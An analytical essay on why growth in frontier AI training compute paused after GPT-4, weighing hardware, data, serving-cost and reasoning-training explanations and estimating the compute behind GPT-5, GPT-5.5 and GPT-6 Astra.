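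### Faults during the run

Patel and Nishball use a calculation to show why large runs break down so often. If each network link between a chip and its switch fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes. Unless the software can recover quickly, the whole run has to go back to its last saved state after each failure.

OpenAI's team described much the same problem. Failure rates were high early in the run because the hardware was new, then fell as the engineers learned what went wrong. The run was so slow at first that the team's status tracker showed an estimated finish as much as two years away. The estimate came down as the team fixed problems and improved the system during the run.

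One bug took a long time to find. It crashed the run perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps and caused several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple summing function in PyTorch, the standard software library they were using, and OpenAI's code used a part of this function that most people's code never reaches. Fixing it stopped the crashes and all the other symptoms.

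These problems probably did not extend the lull by much. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 90 to 165 days, so if a smooth run would have taken 90 days, faults added at most two and a half months. The problems may have mattered more during the year of preparation, when the team did several very large test runs to reduce the risk of failure. But the team was also waiting for the new cluster that year, so the run might not have started earlier even with an easier design.

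OpenAI also gave a different reason for the gap. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, told Big Technology at the time of the release that the company had been largely focused on developing reasoning models. This may be true of many of its researchers, but one of the speakers in the talk said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Both statements could be true at different times, if reasoning work took priority in 2023 and GPT-4.5 did during its final run. Neither suggests that the cluster was ready but idle.

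### When data began to run short

One remark in the talk counts against a purely hardware-based explanation. A speaker said that OpenAI had been limited mostly by compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards data had become the tighter limit in some respects. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the team as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce".

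This seems odd, since the team had just combined several clusters because one was too small. They probably meant that compute was still hard to obtain, but that more of it would now help less unless they also found more text or learned more from each piece.

By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with ten times GPT-4's compute needs about 26 trillion tokens, and one with 100 times needs about 84 trillion. The largest training sets whose size developers had disclosed by the end of 2024 contained 15 to 18 trillion. Developers can reuse the same text several times with little loss, so a tenfold run was feasible, but OpenAI could no longer assume there would be enough good text for any cluster it could build.

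The speakers expected to make progress through many small gains in data efficiency, of 10 or 20% each. They thought there was a lot of room for such gains because they estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. They also expected the scaling laws to hold for a long time. Lockwood, by contrast, called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

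A shortage of data can't explain why the lull began, because the team says the shortage first appeared with GPT-4.5, the model that ended the lull. The shortage better explains why OpenAI did not immediately follow GPT-4.5 with a larger pretraining run.

### Why the models of 2024 were smaller than GPT-4

Developers stayed far below the compute ceiling, and the ceiling does not explain why. With 30,000 H100s, OpenAI could have trained a model with five times GPT-4's compute, but GPT-4o used only about 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4o was also much smaller than GPT-4, as was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil put at about 400 billion parameters. If models had kept growing as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he would have expected nearly 10 trillion parameters by December 2024.

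OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil modelled how cheaply a company could run smaller versions of GPT-4 at various speeds on Nvidia's H200, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of two. The main weakness of this estimate is that nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margins, but no plausible margin would imply that GPT-4o is as large as GPT-4.

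Erdil's main explanation is the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while producing a token for a user takes about two:

total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens produced for users

Serving users therefore costs more than training once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach that point after producing 30 trillion, which would take 300 days at 100 billion tokens a day. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the training text, training costs the same but every answer costs half as much. The resulting model is slightly worse than the best one the same training compute could have produced, but for a company with many users the savings are worth far more than the lost quality.

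Erdil gives several other reasons. The Chinchilla finding favoured smaller models trained on more text. Developers could use a large model to help train a small one, a technique called distillation, which he thinks produced both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models produce many tokens before each answer, which makes a cheap, fast model more valuable. Companies also wanted cheap models to generate artificial training data.

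When OpenAI ignored these incentives with GPT-4.5, it ended up charging $150 per million output tokens, 15 times Erdil's figure for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the model "very large and compute-intensive" and warns that the company might not keep offering it to developers. It also compares the model's scores with those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
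|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, some by a wide margin, although it used only five or six times as much compute if the tenfold figure is right. Extra pretraining clearly still helped. But o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and programming, which many customers were paying for. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that GPT-4.5 lagged behind its competitors on the day it came out.

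Karpathy was less surprised. He remembered taking part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5, and how hard it had been to find good ones. GPT-4.5 likewise seemed to him a little better at everything, in ways that are hard to point to. The early scaling law would predict roughly this, since a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 11%.

The preference for small models made the lull look deeper than the hardware required, but only to a limited extent. Under OpenAI's naming convention, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.35 to the version number. If OpenAI had used a 2023 cluster to its full capacity, it could have released something like a "GPT-4.35" in the first half of 2024. It would then have had to serve that model to a rapidly growing number of users with the same scarce chips.

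## GPT-5: a new generation with less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. That gap is close to the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-5 is the strongest evidence that hardware cycles don't fully explain the lull. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI seems to have finished training about 11 months earlier. OpenAI must have had enough chips for a run of GPT-4.5's size, because it had already done one.

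### What OpenAI released

GPT-5 is a set of models that work as one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model that works through harder ones at length, and a router that chooses between them.

OpenAI had chosen this direction before GPT-4.5 came out. In a post from 12 February 2025, reproduced on the web page *GPT 5*, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought (written-out reasoning before the answer) and that GPT-5 would be a system that included o3. The public's disappointment with GPT-4.5 therefore can't have caused the change of plan, although OpenAI's own tests may have. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

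GPT-5 was about as large an improvement over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Epoch AI compared them using the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Increase in training compute | About 70 times | Unknown, probably less than 10 times |
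| Increase in time horizon | 36 times | 25 times |
| Average doubling time of the horizon | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |

Progress measured by time horizons did not slow, even though training compute grew far less. Time horizons mostly reflect the kind of work that reasoning training improves, so a broader measure might show a smaller gain.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-5 used. If its base model took as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and post-training used the same amount again, the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.6 times GPT-4's. That is well below the tenfold increase over GPT-4 usually attributed to GPT-4.5, but slightly above the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 therefore depends on the evidence that GPT-4.5's training run was about ten times the size of GPT-4's.

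### Epoch AI's explanation

Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that developers had spent little compute on post-training until around September 2024, when researchers developed ways to train models to reason. It said these methods made additional post-training much more useful, and that tripling post-training compute now improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did.

If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1, the usual ratio until then, tripling pretraining adds 200 units, while tripling post-training adds only 2. A company with limited chips would therefore try scaling up post-training first.

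Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. These figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost closer to the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4.

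This shows how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, but OpenAI could also have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training and perhaps produced a better model than either. Epoch AI says there wasn't time. Reasoning training needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data. It is also slower with a large model, which takes longer on each practice task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023.

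The cost of the final run was probably not the obstacle. GPT-4.5's price per token was 15 times GPT-4o's, so the $2 million of practice in Epoch AI's example might have cost $30 million on the larger model, which is small compared with the cost of pretraining it. The argument therefore depends on the time and experiments needed, and Epoch AI supports this part with general reasoning rather than evidence from inside OpenAI.

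Epoch AI also thought the advantage would be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it again would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI did not expect this pace to last much more than a year. Bob McGrew made a similar point in a post quoted by Transformer, saying that pretraining was on hold until the returns on reasoning fell to the same level as those on pretraining.

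### How reliable is the tenfold figure?

The estimate comes from a separate analysis that Epoch AI published in August 2025. Epoch fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of GPT models that don't use reasoning, showing how scores rise with pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. By this method, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

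Epoch AI repeated this with two mathematics tests and with a pair of Claude models. The Claude results ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central estimate of about tenfold. Epoch AI calls the estimates "highly uncertain". It had few models, and it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

The gain from reasoning also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing and editing. GPT-5 could therefore beat a much larger model at mathematics and programming while some other tasks still need large-scale pretraining.

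Much of the improvement comes from letting the model write more before it answers, which costs money every time someone uses it. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to this extra writing and half to training. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), argues that the share from extra writing is larger. Epoch AI had noted that the reasoning-trained Claude model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with its reasoning mode turned off. Ord's calculation accounts for this, since it means that some of the apparent benefit of training came from the model writing more.

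Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
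| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's results come from a single pair of models, and he assumed, as Epoch AI did, that the older was the base for the newer. Training also partly accounts for the figures in the second column, because it taught the model to make good use of long answers. Even so, his analysis suggests that the tenfold saving in training compute comes with greater use of compute when the model answers questions.

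The extra cost of serving users can easily exceed the saving in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models for users in 2024. If one answer in ten became ten times as long, total output would rise by 90%. At the same cost per token, that would add about $1.6 billion a year, compared with the $180 million saved on training in Epoch AI's example.

Reasoning gives a company more control over this spending. With extended thinking, the Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as much, so a long answer from a small model might cost about as much as a short one from GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5's high price applies to every answer, while GPT-5's router can reserve expensive reasoning for questions that need it.

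### Could OpenAI have trained a larger GPT-5?

OpenAI could have afforded another training run as large as GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even at $500 million, a second run would have taken less than 6% of the projected 2025 spending.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs and would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's for three months, You told Transformer. He said that "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI was using 44% of its compute to serve users. If it had 500,000 GPUs, that left 280,000 for everything else, and a run on 250,000 would have left 30,000 for all other research.

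So chip supply can explain why GPT-5 did not use 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but not why it used less than GPT-4.5.

By the end of 2025, a single data centre could do a run of that larger size. Lee estimated in December that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. That is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, not far short of a hundredfold step. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and Fairwater's Wisconsin site to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

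These figures assume that the owner uses all of the hardware for a single training run. They also date from four months after GPT-5's release, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's options when it planned the model. But from December 2025 onwards, at least one data centre was big enough for a much larger run, so data centre size could not explain the absence of one.

### Were giant runs still worth the money?

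Lockwood thinks the industry learned from GPT-4.5 that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". He supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft in the year before OpenAI changed direction, so he knew the practical difficulties firsthand.

His main evidence is the contrast between GPT-4.5 and o1. He infers that OpenAI trained o1 on an older, smaller cluster from three facts: the two models came out close together, Microsoft had mentioned no second giant machine, and OpenAI never published an account of how hard o1 had been to train. This evidence is indirect, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate that o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than the model it was based on. Although o1 was cheaper to train, it got a much better reception than GPT-4.5.

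GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Lockwood assumes that OpenAI earned similar margins on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and that one copy of GPT-4o fitted on a server with eight H100s. GPT-4.5 was priced 15 times higher, so on these assumptions each copy needed about 15 servers, or 120 GPUs. In April 2025, two months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model, and it did so in July.

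However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4.5 was a large model without reasoning training and o1 was a smaller model with it. Comparing a large reasoning model with a small one would better show whether scale still helps. Grok 4 is the nearest example from 2025, and it gives Lockwood some support. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without good enough algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 is a poor test of what OpenAI could have done with the same compute.

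Lockwood attributes the giant sites that opened later to sunk cost. Microsoft conceived its Wisconsin site around the time of GPT-4's release, when larger training runs looked like the obvious next step. By the time the site was ready, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. His other example is Rainier, Amazon's cluster of nearly half a million of its own chips for training Anthropic's models.

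Sunk cost can explain why a company finishes a half-built data centre, but not why it plans new ones. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, Altman told reporters OpenAI would spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres in the near future. However, he was also planning for billions of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI could want far more chips without using them all for one training run, so the planned spending doesn't settle whether Lockwood is right about training.

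Ord agrees that growth in pretraining compute "stalled out", but has since said he doesn't think the scaling laws have failed. A model's ability to predict text may keep improving with compute as before. But companies may be increasing compute more slowly, and each tenfold increase may bring fewer practical benefits. He suggests that developers may already have used the best text, such as books, and are now adding less valuable material. He calls the result at least a temporary slump, and possibly a permanent one.

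One objection is that people judged GPT-4.5, a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, by the standard of the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This weakens the case that returns had fallen, but it doesn't explain why leading developers stopped increasing pretraining compute at the old rate.

### The cost of serving a large model

Hardware may have held OpenAI back indirectly. OpenAI could train a very large model on the chips it had, but perhaps it could not serve one cheaply to millions of people until it had enough of Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

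The difficulty is memory, because the chips have to read the model's parameters to produce each token, and they work best when the whole model fits within a group of chips joined by very fast links. A standard H100 server links eight chips with 0.64 terabytes of memory in total, while a GB200 rack links 72 GPUs with about 14 terabytes, over 20 times as much. Either kind of chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its own memory.

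Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters, 15 times Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, and each takes up one byte. Suppose also that half of the memory in each H100 server has to hold the text of users' conversations. The model then needs nine or ten servers, and each token passes through them in turn:

- **H100 servers:** 3 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 9.4 servers, at 12 milliseconds each, or about 113 milliseconds per token. That is at most 9 tokens per second for each user.
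- **One GB200 rack:** 3 ÷ 14 of the memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds to read. That is at most 190 or so tokens per second.

Actual speeds differ because this leaves out the arithmetic, the network and software tricks. But it shows why a model of this size could be slow on H100s and fast on Blackwell. The difference matters more for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before the user sees an answer.

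It also gives a physical reason for part of Epoch AI's account. During reasoning training, a model generates long answers, so a model that is slow to serve is also slow to train this way. OpenAI may have lacked the time for this training with GPT-4.5 partly because the right machines were not yet available in large numbers.

Blackwell racks started coming online in large numbers around mid-2025. A company with few users could move a large model onto them quickly, but ChatGPT was already the world's fifth-biggest website, according to Altman, so OpenAI might have needed another year or more to install enough racks to make a much larger model its standard one. If so, Blackwell, announced in March 2024, would change what most people use only in the middle or second half of 2026.

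Altman's comments after GPT-5's release fit this explanation. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," he said, according to Fortune, blaming a lack of capacity. He did not say whether those models were larger or spent longer reasoning, and he had an interest in persuading investors that OpenAI needed more data centres.

More recent data suggest that newer hardware relieved the problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the industry's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the links between chips, the areas where Blackwell racks improved most over H100 servers.

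Serving costs explain the lack of large models on sale better than they explain the lack of large training runs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Developers can also serve a model across many separate servers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model with groups of 40 servers. Serving costs also don't easily explain Grok 4's modest lead, since xAI released the model.

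Still, a company has less reason to pay for a giant training run if it can sell the resulting model only in a reduced form. Ord accepts that serving costs helped to stall pretraining, but he sees them as one cause of the slump rather than an argument that there was no slump. The remaining disagreement is whether the slump should end once the hardware improves.

### What each position predicted for 2026

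| Position | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5 |
| Lockwood | Medium-sized models and shorter runs would remain the better investment, with no clear case for still larger clusters |
| Ord | No dated forecast, but a larger run would bring less practical benefit than the same increase did before GPT-4 |
| Serving costs | Larger models would become standard products once Blackwell racks were common, around the middle or end of the year |

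Epoch AI was not certain of its prediction, because a shortage of good text or of practice tasks for reasoning training could have kept runs small. Lockwood wrote in May 2026, when much of the year's hardware was already in place, so his view is less of a forecast than Epoch AI's.

A larger training run alone would not show which of the other explanations was right. Epoch AI expected a larger run because reasoning training would stop being so cheap, and the serving-cost explanation predicts one because Blackwell racks would make large models practical to sell. Ord's view is also compatible with a larger run. The price and performance of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are therefore as important as their size. A large model that OpenAI could offer widely at an ordinary price would support the serving-cost explanation, while one that barely beat smaller rivals would support Ord and Lockwood's view.

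## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: the first large runs on Blackwell

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It trained both on Blackwell chips at its Abilene site, and Astra was its largest training run up to then. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model. A rough calculation gives Astra about 37 times GPT-4's training compute, or about 74 times if OpenAI trained it with 8-bit numbers. Three and a half years after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had therefore probably covered most of a hundredfold step in training compute.

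### GPT-5.5 and the dispute over its training

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Nvidia said that the two companies had brought online the first GB200 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, that this cluster had completed several large training runs, and that GPT-5.5 was the product of "that infrastructure running at full strength".

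SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* disputes the natural reading of these statements. It says OpenAI used the GB200 cluster only for GPT-5.5's post-training, and never at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. If so, OpenAI did the pretraining on other machines, perhaps older ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. His description fits this account, but it would also be true if GPT-5.5 had used exactly 100,000.

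GPT-5.5 seems to have been built from scratch. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. SemiAnalysis calls it OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5.

The disclosure reveals little about the model's size. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, the highest bracket on the form, so the true number could be far larger. OpenAI also reports using GPT-5.4 and various specialised models to write artificial training data, partly for subjects where real data is scarce. The GPT-4.5 team had warned that data was becoming the tighter limit, and artificial data is one way around it.

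### What OpenAI has said about Astra

OpenAI told reporters that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, Axios reported. A Chinese news report on the same briefing, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), adds that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had used this many GPUs for pretraining. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-5.5, Astra was OpenAI's first large pretraining run on Blackwell.

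In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. He said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but did not say whether that work was part of the training run or separate from it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number in a post, and PC Gamer took it to mean 100,000 racks. He must have meant GPUs, because that many racks would hold 7.2 million of them, about ten times OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

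### Estimating the compute

The chip formula needs four numbers, and OpenAI has disclosed only a lower limit for one of them. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, using 16-bit numbers:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 37 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
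|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 37 times |
| The same at 30% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 28 times |
| The same with 150,000 GPUs | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 56 times |
| The same for 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 74 times |
| The same at 8-bit precision | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 74 times |
| 8-bit precision and 180 days | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 148 times |

OpenAI hasn't said what numerical precision it used for Astra. This is the most important unknown, because Blackwell chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia improved Rubin's 8-bit speed far more than its 16-bit speed, so it evidently expects customers to use 8-bit numbers heavily.

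The unofficial reference page *GPT-6* gives weak evidence about the length of the run. It dates the start of training to about January 2026 and the end of pretraining to about July, which is roughly 180 days. OpenAI probably didn't have 100,000 GPUs working on Astra for all of that time, because it was also using Blackwell chips at Abilene for GPT-5.5, which came out in late April. If Astra had half of the 100,000 GPUs for the first three months and all of them for the next three, the total would be 56 times GPT-4's compute at 16 bits.

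These figures leave out post-training, which counts towards training compute. If pretraining ended in July, OpenAI had at most about two months for post-training, and *GPT-6* records a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. Post-training on the same machines could still have added a third or more to the compute of a 90-day run.

Set beside Thompson's figures for GPT-4, the starting estimate also shows where the increase came from.

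| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 0.312 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 times |
| Number of chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 times |
| Utilisation | 33% | 40% | 1.2 times |
| Length of run | 95 days | 90 days | 0.95 times |

Faster chips contributed more than additional chips did, unlike in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when chip speed rose only 2.4-fold. This supports the chip-cycle explanation, although the eightfold gain took two generations of chips. But OpenAI could have done the run on about 250,000 H100s instead of Blackwell chips, and xAI already had 200,000 chips of roughly that speed in early 2025.

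The increase in compute over GPT-4.5 was much smaller. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, Astra used about 3.7 times as much as GPT-4.5. Hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5 put that ratio between 1.8 and 7. The difference could be even smaller if OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at 8 bits and Astra at 16. A calculation in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 on 100,000 H100s at 8 bits, not far below the starting estimate for Astra.

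### A hundredfold step, or only a new name?

By OpenAI's old convention, a model called GPT-6 should have used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, because it is two whole numbers further on. That would be about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and nobody has a cluster that could do it. The same convention gives a more fitting name for Astra:

4 + log(37) ÷ log(100) ≈ 4.8

At 8 bits the answer is 4.9, and if the run also lasted 180 days it is 5.1. Astra therefore used roughly the compute that people had expected of GPT-5. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up with the earlier models, and Astra's run was probably close to that.

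OpenAI could have completed the full hundredfold step without much more hardware. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, the run would take 135,000 GPUs 90 days. At 16 bits, it would take 270,000 GPUs for the same period, or 100,000 for eight months. Huang wrote that OpenAI would have 400,000 GPUs for its next models, which is enough for a hundredfold run at either precision.

The time that this took depends on the starting point.

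| Starting point | Date | Months until Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 42 |
| Announcement of Blackwell | March 2024 | About 30 |
| First volume shipments of Blackwell | November 2024 to January 2025 | 20 to 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 |

The 42 months since GPT-4 are a better guide to the growth of compute than the 13 months since GPT-5, because GPT-5 was a fairly small run. Over those 42 months, a 37-fold increase works out to 2.8-fold a year and a 74-fold increase to 3.4-fold, both below the long-run trend of 4- to 5-fold a year. Only the most generous assumptions in the table of estimates, 8-bit numbers and a 180-day run, give a rate within that range, at 4.2-fold a year.

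Hardware accounted for only part of the wait. According to Axios, OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing after it found that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

But OpenAI could hardly have done such a run much earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity, including what it needed for serving users, was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to 250,000 H100s. That is more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2023, about two-thirds of its capacity at the end of 2024 and about a seventh at the end of 2025.

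This is strong evidence that hardware ruled out a run of Astra's size during the lull. It doesn't show why OpenAI had so few chips in 2023, since a company that expected more from large runs might have ordered more chips earlier. Hardware was still scarce in 2026. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had dropped its video generator, Sora, because it was short of compute and had to concentrate on fewer things.

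### Other developers' runs in 2026

Outsiders know more about how many chips the other leading developers have than about how those developers have used them. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the share of it that a run on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s would use. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share needed for a run like Astra's |
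|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 41% |

All five could have done a training run of Astra's size in 2026, though SpaceXAI would have had to use a large part of its capacity. The starting estimate of Astra's training compute is about 1.5 times that of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026.

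Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the most likely rival to Astra in size. A rough estimate of its training compute is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 60 times GPT-4's. This assumes that Anthropic trained it for three months at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, on chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s. That many chips would be about a sixth of the company's capacity at the end of 2025, which is plausible, but the estimate is still a guess based on what Anthropic could have done.

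The estimates are 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5 and 7.8 × 10²⁶ for Astra, but the first assumes 8-bit numbers and the second 16-bit. If both companies trained at 8 bits, Astra's estimate rises to 1.6 × 10²⁷, and the difference is far too small to tell which run was larger.

### Did the larger run pay?

Astra is the best test so far of the claim that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but the results are mixed. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same week. The first three rows are indices that combine several tests.

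| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 | 164 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |

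The last three rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and a company naturally chooses tests on which its model does well. Astra's gains in mathematics and science are still large. OpenAI also used the model to prove new results about the gaps between prime numbers, including an improvement to a bound that had, in one respect, stood for more than 80 years.

Outside testers' results were more mixed. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Lee ranks Astra first overall but behind Fable 5.1 at programming. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, although Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token. This tie is the best evidence in the results for Lockwood's view that giant runs are a poor investment.

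Epoch AI's first reading on launch day was 169, higher than Lee's. Even that was within the uncertainty of the existing trend for reasoning models, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a round-up of early reactions. So OpenAI's largest run continued the trend rather than speeding up progress. The trend already reflects years of rapid growth in computing, and OpenAI might have fallen behind it without a larger run, though the result could still be seen as disappointing for so much compute.

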